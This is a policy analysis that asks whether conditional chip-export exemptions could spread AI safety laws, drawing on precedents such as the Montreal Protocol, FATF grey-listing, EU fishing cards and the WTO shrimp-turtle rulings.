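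The EU's own evaluations suggest that the United States lost little by refusing. In 2005 the European Commission called the right's economic effect unproven. The number of databases produced in the EU had fallen back to about its level before the directive took effect, while the American industry had grown without such a right. The Commission listed repeal as an option but kept the law, which European publishers supported. In 2018 it again found no proven effect on database production or the industry's competitiveness.

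If the condition had worked, the world's largest producer of databases would have adopted a rule of doubtful value. A conditional exemption for AI safety rules carries the same risk, because it can push other countries to adopt a useless test as easily as a useful one. A country that wants others to copy its law should first evaluate that law at home. The EU did not evaluate its database directive until nine years after adopting it.

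### Ozone

The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) limits substances that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its Article 4 required members to ban imports of these substances from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would lose its foreign supply and many of its customers. The import ban also gave companies less reason to move CFC factories to countries without limits.

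Article 4 exempts a non-member from the ban if the members decide, based on its data, that it fully complies with the treaty's limits. The members set out the procedure in 1992 in UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*. A country had to declare its compliance and submit figures by 31 March 1993. It was then provisionally exempt until the members' next annual meeting, where they would make a final decision after a committee had examined the figures. The country also had to comply with Article 4 itself by restricting its own trade with other non-members. Trager and colleagues' strong version of certification contains the same requirement.

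Few countries outside the treaty used the exemption, because joining brought more benefits for the same effort. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists an early decision on Colombia. Most later decisions concern countries that belonged to the treaty but had not yet ratified an amendment, such as Belgium, Poland and Portugal in 2005 and Kenya and Bolivia in 2012. The exemption prevented unwanted trade bans when parliaments were slow to ratify.

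When the Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, 29 countries and the European Community had ratified it, and together they used about 82% of the controlled substances. China joined in June 1991, South Korea in February 1992 and India in June 1992. In September 2009 the protocol became the first UN treaty that every country had ratified.

### Trade bans, money and substitutes

The trade ban was one of several reasons to join, and many rich countries had enough reason without it. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, which was more than a hundred times the estimated cost of $21 billion. Substitutes lowered the cost further. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell their replacements.

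For China and India, money probably mattered more than the threat of an export ban. Both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage. The treaty already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet its limits. In June 1990 the members added a fund to pay those countries' costs. It had up to $240 million for its first three years, a third of which depended on more countries joining, above all China and India. Both joined within two years. The approaching export ban may have hurried them, but it was already expected before the fund existed and had not been enough to bring them in.

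South Korea is better evidence that the trade ban worked. It had been expanding its own production of CFCs, and it exported cars, electronics and refrigerators to countries in the treaty. It joined without asking the fund for money.

In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol amended it to cut HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) sets out a ban on trade in HFCs with countries outside the amendment that starts only in 2033. More than 160 countries had ratified the amendment by 2025, eight years before they could lose any trade. Some may have ratified early to avoid the ban, but finance, substitutes and the habit of cooperation probably explain more of the ratifications. The ban can still be useful. Barrett's models suggest that such a threat works by making each country confident that others will join, and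 a ban that succeeds in this way is seldom applied.

### How AI safety rules compare

| | Chip designs | Databases | Ozone | AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of adopting | Low | Higher costs for people who reuse data | Falling as substitutes arrived; a fund helped poorer countries | Low for a mild test, possibly high for approval before release |
| Governments needed | About twenty | Mainly one | Nearly all | Few at first, but including the United States and China |
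| Domestic opponents | Weak | Strong and organised | Weaker once producers had substitutes to sell | Strong where frontier developers are based |
| Suited adopters anyway | Yes, if they designed chips | Doubtful | Yes, for most | Disputed |
| Ease of checking | Easy | Easy on paper, but never tried on the United States | Fairly easy | Hard |

AI safety rules could be inexpensive for a country to adopt, like chip-design protection, or expensive, like database protection. A duty to publish a safety framework costs a government almost nothing, and a country that imports chips but has no frontier developer could accept much stricter duties at little cost. Requiring approval before release would cost the United States and China far more if it delayed their best models. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the CFC substitutes, which let producers give up a dangerous product and keep their customers.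 The closest equivalent would be cheaper and more reliable safety testing.

AI rules would need fewer governments to take part than ozone rules did. A handful of countries host nearly all frontier developers and most of the largest data centres, but CFCs came from factories and refrigerators nearly everywhere. However, the ozone treaty could start without China and India and still address most of the damage, while in Jensen and colleagues' model a single reckless developer outside an AI scheme undoes much of its benefit.

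Opposition will probably be strongest in the countries that matter most, as it was for databases. American publishers could get around the database rule by opening a European office. AI developers could not get around a chip ban that way, though they might rent computing power abroad. Companies could also disagree among themselves about the rules. DuPont supported worldwide limits on ozone-depleting chemicals once it expected to sell the replacements, and a developer that already pays for thorough testing may want its rivals to bear the same cost.

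Whether the rules suit a government even without an exemption depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. By 1988 scientists had linked the ozone hole to CFCs, and officials could quantify the harm. Governments have no comparable estimate for AI catastrophes. A shared scientific assessment might therefore encourage adoption as much as an exemption would, because it could raise B in every country at once.

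AI compares worst with the older cases in how easily compliance can be checked. Ozone officials can compare one country's reported exports with another's imports, and they can sample the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and China then closed illegal factories. Skipping an AI safety test leaves no comparable physical trace. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but they would still depend on companies' records to learn how a model behaved before release.

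Three cases can't show which of these five conditions matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. The schemes also differed in design. The chip law offered temporary relief and the Database Directive did not, so American opposition may not be the only reason the EU failed. The ozone treaty combined its trade ban with a fund, and no country faced the ban for long before the fund existed, so their effects can't be separated.

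Advanced AI chips are also more valuable and harder to replace than what the older schemes withheld. The chip-design and database schemes withheld a legal right that companies could partly replace by other means, and the ozone treaty withheld chemicals that were becoming obsolete. Withholding AI chips might overcome opposition that defeated the database rule, but it would also give target countries a stronger reason to build up another supplier.

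## Statistical studies of blacklists and trade preferences

Some regimes, unlike the three older schemes, have pressured dozens of countries one by one, so researchers can compare those countries with the rest. The most studied of these regimes is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and names the countries that fall short. Researchers have also studied trade benefits tied to human or labour rights, and the EU's warning cards for countries that tolerate illegal fishing.

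### How a country gets on and off the FATF's lists

The FATF has about 40 members and no power to bind anyone, but affiliated regional bodies have brought nearly every other country under its 40 recommendations. The recommendations include making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are.

About once a decade, experts from other governments and international bodies examine a country's laws and then visit it. They rate it on each recommendation and on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually seize criminals' money. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country enters a review if it rates poorly on 20 or more recommendations, on three of six core ones, or on most of the outcomes. It then has a year to fix the main problems. If it makes too little progress, it agrees to an action plan and goes on the "grey list".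 Once it has finished the plan, experts visit again to confirm that the reforms will last (FATF 2025).

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). A separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

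Any penalty from grey-listing comes from banks, since the listing itself does not forbid any transaction. Banks can face large fines for handling criminal money, so they may check payments from a listed country more closely, charge more for them, or stop doing business there. As with a conditional exemption, a country gets relief by meeting criteria that others set.

### Whether listed countries legislated sooner

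In 2009 about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism, and by 2015 more than 100 did. The FATF began issuing its current lists in February 2010. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that the lists led banks to move money out of listed countries, and that this pushed governments to legislate.

Morse tracked how long countries took to adopt a strong law. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she estimated that listed countries had an almost 100% chance of having one after 60 months, compared with about 25% for other countries. She also estimated that listing made a country eight times as likely to adopt such a law.

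The difference is very large, and the pattern fits her explanation. None of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, when about a fifth of the never-listed countries did, so the listed countries started behind and overtook the others. Listed countries that relied most on cross-border banking moved fastest. Banking associations in several countries lobbied for the new rules, although banks usually resist regulation.

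But the FATF listed the countries with the largest gaps, which had the most to fix. A grey-listed country has also promised to reform, as FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains, and it gets expert advice on how to do so. Morse's comparison therefore measures the effect of the promise, the plan and the advice as well as any reaction from banks. A cleaner test would compare countries with 19 and 20 poor ratings, which should be much alike except that only those with 20 enter review automatically. However, few countries fall so close to the threshold, and governments can dispute their ratings before they become final.

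The FATF's own figures are less informative. By October 2024 it had publicly identified 112 countries and removed 85 of them (76%) after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a text reposted by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN. But the FATF both sets the criteria for removal and judges whether countries meet them, and the figures include no comparison with countries it did not list.

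### Whether banks punish listed countries

Morse estimated that foreign banks' lending to banks in listed countries fell by about 14%. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets react this way. The original estimate covered only ten of the 47 listed countries, because economic data were missing for the rest. When all 47 were included, the estimated fall was less than 3% and could easily have been due to chance. Compliance specialists also said that banks screen customers against dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed files on individual clients, which tell them more than a country's name does.

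On this view, governments reform because they believe being blacklisted will harm them, whether or not it does. Such a threat is easy to make, but it may stop working once enough governments have been listed and noticed little harm. A chip ban would not have this weakness, because a country can see whether it is receiving chips.

The newest estimate supports Morse. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) first used an algorithm to pick out the economic conditions most likely to distort the comparison. After adjusting for these, they estimated that inflows of money fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published a decision, when little else about the country should have changed, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Changes in outflows were less clear. The second estimate would be too low if banks acted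 before the announcement, and another shock in the same weeks could bias it in either direction.

The period studied may explain part of the disagreement. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, found that listing was associated with worse economic results mainly between 2008 and 2015. From February 2016, the FATF added only countries that had committed to a plan, and some indicators, such as stock market value, improved after these listings. Investors may have come to see grey-listing as a sign that a government was cooperating.

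An earlier FATF blacklist, which named 15 places in June 2000, was openly coercive, with members ready to impose anything from warnings to full economic sanctions. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, reports that all but one of these places, Nauru, made concessions quickly enough to satisfy the FATF. Nershi compared each listed country with a weighted mix of others and found that blacklisting contributed to lower GDP per person over the following decade in a third of the countries studied. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that the FATF suspended this list largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund criticised it. An AI scheme that depended on open sanctions could also get quick concessions and then lose the support it needed to continue.

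### Trade benefits tied to rights

The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton examined whether trade agreements make governments less violent towards their own citizens. Her 2005 study covered 177 countries from 1972 to 2002 and rated governments' conduct, rather than their laws, on a five-point scale of political killings, torture and imprisonment. Governments often became less repressive under agreements with "hard" standards, which let a partner withdraw trade benefits over abuses. Agreements that only mentioned rights made no consistent difference, and neither did human rights treaties.

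A government planning a crackdown has good reason not to sign a hard agreement, which makes it difficult to tell whether such agreements change behavior. Suppose that 50 countries could seek a trade benefit that requires passing a law, and 20 of them were going to pass it anyway. Sixteen of those 20 apply, since they would meet the condition regardless, but only four of the other 30 do. Even if the benefit changes no government's decision, 80% of the applicants end up with the law (16 of 20), compared with 13% of the rest (4 of 30). A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the benefit made countries six times as likely to pass the law.

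In 2013 Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt tried to correct for this by matching countries in hard agreements with similar countries outside them. Most of the apparent effect disappeared. They could match countries only on measurable traits, such as income and past repression, and a government's willingness to reform is hard to measure.

Leverage can also work before a country signs an agreement. Moonhawk Kim found in 2012 that developing countries improved their protection of workers before concluding trade agreements with the United States, apparently to make themselves acceptable partners. A study that measures only changes after signing would miss this effect. It would also miss the effect of an AI exemption if governments passed their laws while applying for it, as South Korea did with its extra privacy rules.

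| Study | What it compares | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | How soon listed and unlisted countries pass a law | Listed countries had larger gaps and had promised to reform |
| Spilker and Böhmelt | Countries matched on measured traits | Differences in willingness that nobody measured |
| Nershi | Each listed country and a weighted mix of others | Unusual economies, such as offshore financial centres, have no close match |
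| Lagarda and Verastegui | Money flows just before and after an announcement | Early reactions by banks and other events at the same time |

The last two designs deal best with the selection problem, but they measure economic harm, not changes in law. The evidence on laws comes from weaker comparisons. An AI scheme could produce better evidence if it assessed similar countries in random order. Researchers could then compare the countries assessed first with those still waiting, at least until the waiting countries began changing their laws in anticipation.

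Cambodia's experience shows that the effect of a trade preference depends heavily on the condition attached to it. Under a 1999 textile agreement, the United States could raise Cambodia's export quota each year if working conditions in its garment factories improved, and the International Labour Organization inspected the factories. Conditions improved, though later research found that progress slowed after 2006, when the inspectors stopped publishing results for named factories. In 2020, the EU withdrew tariff-free access for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to Europe because the government had suppressed the political opposition, but the government did not give way. Better factory ventilation requires little sacrifice from a ruling party, but it could lose power in a free election.

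### Warning cards for illegal fishing

Since 2010 the EU has accepted most imported sea fish only with a certificate from the country whose flag the boat flies. If that country fails to control its fleet, the European Commission can give it a formal warning, called a "yellow card". If the country does not improve, it gets a "red card" and the EU bans its fish. By 2024 the Commission had warned more than 25 countries, and the EU had banned fish from only a handful of them. That is too few for strong statistics, so most of the evidence comes from individual countries.

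South Korea received a yellow card in November 2013. It tightened its law on distant-water fishing, began tracking its ships from a new monitoring centre, and was clear of the warning by April 2015. Thailand received its card in April 2015. It replaced its fisheries law within the year and set up port inspections and satellite tracking, and the Commission lifted the card in January 2019. Both governments filled specific gaps that the Commission had listed, which is good evidence that the cards mattered. But the United States was also pressing both countries, and journalists had exposed slavery on Thai boats.

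Thailand's reforms have become less secure since the Commission lifted its card. In December 2024, under pressure from the fishing industry, the lower house of parliament passed a bill to loosen several of the controls. The Commission can issue a second card, as it has done with Ghana and Panama, but it has to notice the decline and start again. Vietnam's case shows the value of keeping a card in place until a country enforces its rules. Vietnam passed a new fisheries law within a month of its yellow card in 2017, but it still had the card eight years later because its control of boats remained weak.

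### Laws without enforcement

About 96% of countries comply or largely comply with the FATF's recommendation to criminalise money laundering, according to Nershi, but firms often fail to carry out the required identity checks. In field experiments where researchers posed as customers to test firms, the compliance rate was 30% in the United States and 52% in the UK, both founding members of the FATF.

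Nershi also studied trades on cryptocurrency exchanges, where customer checks apply above a certain amount. An unusually large number of trades just below that amount suggests that customers are splitting payments to avoid the checks. Nershi found that countries with similar laws enforced them very differently, and that the FATF's evaluations did not capture the difference well.

It is even less clear whether the laws reduce crime. Morse reported that terrorist attacks and deaths fell after countries adopted comprehensive laws on terrorist financing, but warned that those governments may have been taking other measures at the same time. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* described preliminary research in which terrorism was still rising three years after a country's listing, but a rising threat can also be a reason for listing. The effect on money laundering is harder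 to measure because there is no reliable count of the crime.

The FATF has responded by rating how well a system works as well as what the law says. Lagarda and Verastegui note that the round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives more weight to practice. An AI regime could go further and adapt the method of using fake customers. Inspectors could submit a model with a known dangerous ability to a country's safety regulator and see whether its testers find the ability. Inspectors would then be able to identify a regulator that approves everything, which they could not do by reading the statute.

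### What listing costs poorer countries

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that only 40–70% of it came back after a country left the list. Banks that have closed a relationship have little reason to pay to rebuild it. The incomplete recovery gives governments a stronger reason to avoid being listed, but it reduces the reward for reform once they are on the list.

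Small countries can lose far more. Morse said that for a time no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru, and that some Caribbean countries had gone from four or five international banks to one. Other banking rules also contributed to the banks' withdrawal. Nershi found that the earlier blacklist hardly affected the GDP of poorer countries, probably because they had smaller service industries, but GDP may not reflect the effect on families that depend on money sent from abroad.

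Critics also object to who writes the rules. A country like Fiji may have little financial crime and still have to pass the full set of laws. Insight Threat Intelligence counted 12 African countries on the grey list in mid-2025. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, took longer than many listed countries to adopt comprehensive laws. Critics of the fishing cards make a similar point about China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet and had not received a card by 2025.

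The Commission replies that its cards only hold countries to duties they already have under international law. The FATF has changed its procedure to give priority to members, rich countries and places with large financial sectors, and it now mostly leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. The least developed countries that do enter review can have two years to improve instead of one. FATF (2024) expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next cycle. This is a substantial concession, and it suggests that many earlier listings did little for global security.

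### What an AI regime could copy

Under the more successful schemes, governments knew in advance what they had to fix. The FATF's numerical thresholds make it harder to spare an ally or single out a rival, though diplomats can still lobby over the ratings. Governments designing an AI regime could write comparable criteria for the four duties that most frontier AI laws share. They would struggle to write an equivalent of the 11 outcomes the FATF uses to rate effectiveness, because there is no agreed measure of safety.

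Peer review would also be possible, and the certification body that Trager and colleagues proposed would rely on something similar. Officials who have run a testing programme know where another country's programme is likely to be weak, but they may be lenient with a country that will soon evaluate them. Because AI companies keep their training methods secret, reviewers would have to focus on the regulator's staff, decisions and response to test cases.

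A market reaction is harder to arrange. Lenders and insurers might charge more for data centres in a country with a poor rating, but only if they expected the rating to affect their profits, for instance because the country might later lose access to chips. Banks watch the FATF's lists partly because their own regulators fine them for careless checks. Without a similar penalty for companies that supply computing power, an AI list might attract little attention. Arden could create such a penalty by making its cloud companies liable for renting chips to developers in countries that had failed the test. It would then need to watch for companies that abandoned small, harmless markets to avoid the paperwork, as banks did.

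Technical help is the easiest feature to provide. The FATF's regional bodies advise governments during the year before a possible listing and while those governments carry out their plans, and some reforms would probably not have happened without that advice. Arden could lend testers to Belmark, share its methods for evaluating models, and help train inspectors. This would make the law easier to apply, so Belmark would be less tempted to comply only on paper.

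## What courts and trade tribunals have required of equivalence tests

An AI exemption scheme would break at least two basic rules of world trade unless it qualified for an exception. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears complaints about those rules, has judged one conditional exemption, in a dispute over shrimp and sea turtles. The United States lost that case in 1998 because of how it ran its equivalence test, and won in 2001 after improving the test.

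### The rules a chip ban would break

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the WTO's main treaty on goods. *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) describes the system's two central principles as equal treatment of all trading partners and no discrimination between imported and domestic goods. Article XI also generally stops members from banning or limiting imports or exports, though they may tax them.

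If Arden banned chip exports and exempted Belmark but not Corland, the ban would break Article XI and the exemption would break the rule on equal treatment. A tax on chip exports, waived for countries that qualified, would comply with Article XI but still break the equal treatment rule. The United States could not use such a tax because its constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Article XX of the GATT allows exceptions for listed purposes, such as protecting human life or health and conserving natural resources that could run out. A government that uses one of these exceptions must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail. Article XXI has a separate exception for essential security interests.

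AI safety rules fit best under the exception for protecting human life, which covers only "necessary" measures. Arden would have to show that its ban helped prevent harm and that no milder measure would do as much. Belmark could suggest that Arden sell chips to any company that accepted safety tests and inspections, whatever its country's laws. Arden would then need to explain why a company's promise was not enough without a regulator to enforce it.

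### Shrimp and sea turtles

Sea turtles drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers. In its 1998 report on a dispute over shrimp imports, the WTO Appellate Body, the organisation's appeals court, traced the dispute to US regulations from 1987. These required US trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, or to limit how long they towed their nets in areas where many turtles died. A 1989 law, Section 609, barred shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection.

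The US government at first applied the law only to the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave countries there three years to adapt. In December 1995 an American court ordered the government to apply it worldwide by May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand asked for a WTO panel in January 1997 (Shaffer 2017, *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*).

The Appellate Body accepted the law's purpose because turtles could die out, they migrated through American waters, and American trawlers had the same duty to protect them. It also held that a government may sometimes make access to its market depend on another country's policies, since many of the listed exceptions involve such conditions. But it objected to how officials had applied the law, including the "intended and actual coercive effect" on foreign governments.

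Congress left the law alone, and the State Department rewrote its guidelines in July 1999.

| | Practice that lost in 1998 | Practice that won in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Countries had to require the same devices as the United States | Countries could use any programme that was comparably effective |
| Local conditions | Officials did not ask whether the devices suited local waters | Officials had to take differences in fishing conditions into account |
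| Shrimp caught safely in a country that failed the test | Banned | Allowed, one shipment at a time |
| Procedure | No hearing, written reasons or appeal | Written reasons, and a chance to respond before the final decision |
| Negotiation | Serious talks with countries in the Americas only | Serious talks with Indian Ocean and South-East Asian countries too |

Under the new guidelines, a country could also qualify if its shrimp fishing did not threaten turtles, for example because its waters had no turtles or its fishers used only traditional methods.

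The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2001) addresses Malaysia's challenge to the revised test. Malaysia argued that the United States should have been required to conclude an agreement, because otherwise any member could offer talks on its own "unilaterally defined standards" and then impose them. The judges rejected this argument because requiring an agreement would have given every negotiating partner a veto. Malaysia also complained that the guidelines did not cover nets meant for fish, in which its turtles died. The judges replied that a test must be flexible enough to consider each country's conditions but need not contain a special clause for each one.

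Malaysia's first objection still has some force, because a powerful country can negotiate seriously, refuse to compromise and keep its ban. The 2001 panel tried to limit this by approving the American measure only while "serious good faith efforts" to reach an agreement continued.

Raghavan (1998), in *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction*, reported that a range of members objected to the original ruling too, accusing the judges of exceeding their powers and deciding on political grounds. Many developing countries feared that rich ones would use the ruling to attach more conditions to trade.

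A lawful test does not guarantee that countries will comply. The United States later withdrew India's certification because Indian trawlers were not using the devices. Most of the shrimp India exports is farmed, and the ban does not cover farmed shrimp, so the Indian government had little reason to comply quickly.

### Exemptions granted for other reasons

In 2007 the Appellate Body ruled on a Brazilian ban on imports of retreaded tyres. Brazil said that waste tyres bred mosquitoes and caught fire, and the judges accepted that the ban could protect health. But Brazil had exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur after losing a case before the bloc's tribunal. The judges found this discrimination unjustifiable because the exemption had nothing to do with health. If Arden exempted an ally to settle a tariff dispute, Corland could similarly argue that the exemption had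 nothing to do with AI safety.

In 2014, China lost a WTO case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. China said it was conserving them, but the WTO judges found that it had not placed comparable limits on its own users. The conservation exception explicitly requires domestic restrictions, unlike the exception for protecting human life. Even so, a country that withheld chips for safety while leaving its own developers unregulated would struggle to show that it was treating countries fairly.

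### The case against the carbon border levy

The EU's carbon border levy faces a similar legal challenge. Russia requested consultations in May 2025, but the EU declined. The EU also blocked Russia's first request for a panel, in July 2026, but a second request leads to a panel automatically (dpa-AFX, *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln*, 2026). The WTO set up the panel on 25 September. Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties (Bangkokbiznews, *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’*, 2026). The panel had not ruled by early December.

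Much of Russia's complaint is about procedure. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists Russia's objections to the reporting duties, emissions calculation method, default values and verification requirements. Russia also says that the free allowances the EU gives its own industry are an illegal export subsidy. Garg explains that a sector's eligibility for these allowances depends partly on how much it trades, including exports, so Russia argues that the EU rewards exporting.

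Either side in a dispute over the EU's carbon border charge could cite the shrimp rulings. Critics can point out that countries that cut emissions through regulation get no deduction, much as countries that protected turtles in other ways failed the first American test. The EU can reply that cleaner factories owe less, so effective regulation does lower the charge.

Even if Russia wins, it may gain little. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU said it had effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia because of the war in Ukraine. The EU will answer the panel's questions but not deal with Russia directly, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026). A ruling would matter more to the third parties, which could bring the same claims themselves. Euronews'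 *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reported in October that the United States was instead investigating the levy as a discriminatory trade rule.

### Security claims

A country that banned chip exports would probably invoke the security exception, because it sounds less demanding. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. But the action must either concern nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

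The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case about Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel held that it could judge whether an emergency existed, that a government must state its security interests in good faith, and that its measure must plausibly protect them. Russia still won because the two countries had been in armed conflict since 2014.

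In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The United States had pointed to excess production around the world, but the panels found that this was not an emergency in international relations.

On this reasoning, a ban on chip exports to the Chinese military has a good chance of qualifying, but a ban on exports to Switzerland because it does not test AI models before release is much less likely to qualify. Arden could argue that an untested model threatens everyone, but the panels were looking for a grave crisis between states, which is different from a risk posed by private developers in a friendly country. Conditions unrelated to safety would further weaken the claim.

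These rulings may not restrain the United States. In December 2022, China complained to the WTO about the chip export controls the United States had introduced that October. The American government replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle national security questions. The complaint did not move past consultations in its first two years.

### Rulings that nobody can enforce

The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but there are no judges to hear the appeal, so the ruling never becomes binding. The United States appealed the steel rulings in this way. In February 2026 it also appealed a panel report in China's case against American clean-energy tax credits (SUFE, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, 2026). The EU criticises the practice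 but appealed a report in a case brought by Indonesia (WTO, *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*, 2025).

In November 2026, 132 WTO members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused again, saying that the judges had created obligations that members never accepted and that it had identified 56 examples of this.

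Some WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. If the United States imposed the restriction, Belmark could win before a panel and still get no binding ruling, and so no WTO permission to retaliate. If the EU imposed it, a target country that had also joined the arbitration agreement could get a final decision.

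The system still works in part. In the EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AS DELIVERED AT THE SPECIAL DSB MEETING, 19 MARCH 2026* (2026), the EU asked for arbitration over Indonesia's request to retaliate in another dispute. Panels still publish their findings. A report against Arden could make it harder for Arden to persuade other chip suppliers to join its scheme, and easier for Belmark to justify retaliating without the WTO's permission. Barrett and Dannenberg's model suggests that such retaliation could stop a club from forming.

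### What the EU counts as coercion

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU impose countermeasures such as tariffs in response to foreign economic coercion. Under the regulation, a country engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes in its legitimate sovereign choices.

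Officials must also consider how severe the pressure is, whether it forms a pattern, and how far it intrudes on sovereignty. They must consider whether the country applying the pressure is acting on an internationally recognised concern and whether it first seriously tried to settle the matter by negotiation or in court, both of which count in its favour. The regulation names peace and security, human rights, the environment and climate change as examples of such concerns. The EU could cite climate change in defence of its own carbon levy.

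A demand that a country match export controls, such as the one in the MATCH Act, closely fits the definition of coercion. The United States would restrict trade unless the Netherlands changed its licensing rules, which no treaty obliges it to do. Keeping advanced machines from a rival's military is a recognised security concern, and American diplomats have negotiated for years. But Dutch officials could reply that the latest bill sets a deadline for agreement and also protects American companies' market position. The EU would have a reasonable case for calling the demand coercion.

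A chip exemption for countries with AI safety rules is harder to classify. A US exemption would affect trade and reward countries for adopting a law, and the EU's AI Act might well fail the equivalence test. But a rule that applied to every country would be weaker evidence that the United States was trying to change a particular European decision. The purpose would also matter, because preventing mass deaths is close to the concerns that the regulation names, and the list is not exhaustive. The EU would have a stronger complaint if the test also required European governments to share AI companies' wealth in a particular way.

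### Whether withholding a benefit can be coercion

Supporters of leverage can argue that nobody has a right to Arden's chips, so refusing to sell them cannot be coercion. The International Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 1986, after the United States had cut aid to Nicaragua, reduced its sugar quota and then stopped trading with it. The court held that these measures did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, because a state may end trade when it likes unless it has promised otherwise.

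The argument is weaker for WTO members, because they have promised otherwise. In the Nicaragua case, the court found that the US trade embargo broke a friendship treaty with Nicaragua. The EU takes a broader view of customary law than the court did. Its regulation treats trade restrictions as unlawful coercion if they are serious enough, and it covers failures to act as well as actions.

The moral question depends on what Belmark could otherwise expect. In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or morally expected course of events. A threat leaves a person worse off than that baseline if they refuse, while an offer leaves them better off if they accept. If Belmark has bought chips for years, a proposal to ban sales to it unless it passes a law looks like a threat. For China, which already faces a ban, the same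 terms would look more like an offer, though Beijing would reply that the existing ban was wrong.

What people should morally expect may differ from what normally happens. A pharmacist who stops selling a dangerous drug to customers without a prescription is not coercing them, even if he used to sell it freely, because he should not have done so. If it is wrong to supply chips for training dangerous models that nobody tests, Arden can make the same defence. That defence would not cover a ban on grain, which has no connection with the danger, or conditions on Belmark's electricity prices. It also assumes that Arden is right about the risk, which many governments would dispute.

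Pressure can also be both coercive and justified, as most people think some sanctions against an aggressor are. Arden would do better to defend its purpose and procedure than to deny applying pressure. Belmark's best remaining complaint would be that it had no say in a standard it had to meet, which serious negotiations would partly address.

### What S. 4214 would have to add to "comparable"

The U.S. Senate bill S. 4214 would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without "comparable" laws. Section 609 also used the word "comparable", and the United States lost its case because officials applied the word as if it meant "the same". A court could accept the word in S. 4214 only if the bill or its regulations controlled how the Commerce Department applied it.

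The bill should state what each foreign law has to achieve and accept any method that works about as well. If the bill requires approval before release, the test could be whether a regulator can find a dangerous ability in a model and stop the company from releasing it. The EU could then argue that its power to restrict a model's sale meets the standard in another way. Equivalence would be harder to judge here than under the shrimp rule, where officials could count drowned turtles.

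The conditions on wealth, union jobs and electricity bills also make the ban harder to defend legally. The exception for human life would probably not cover them, and keeping them would make the ban look like a disguised restriction on trade.

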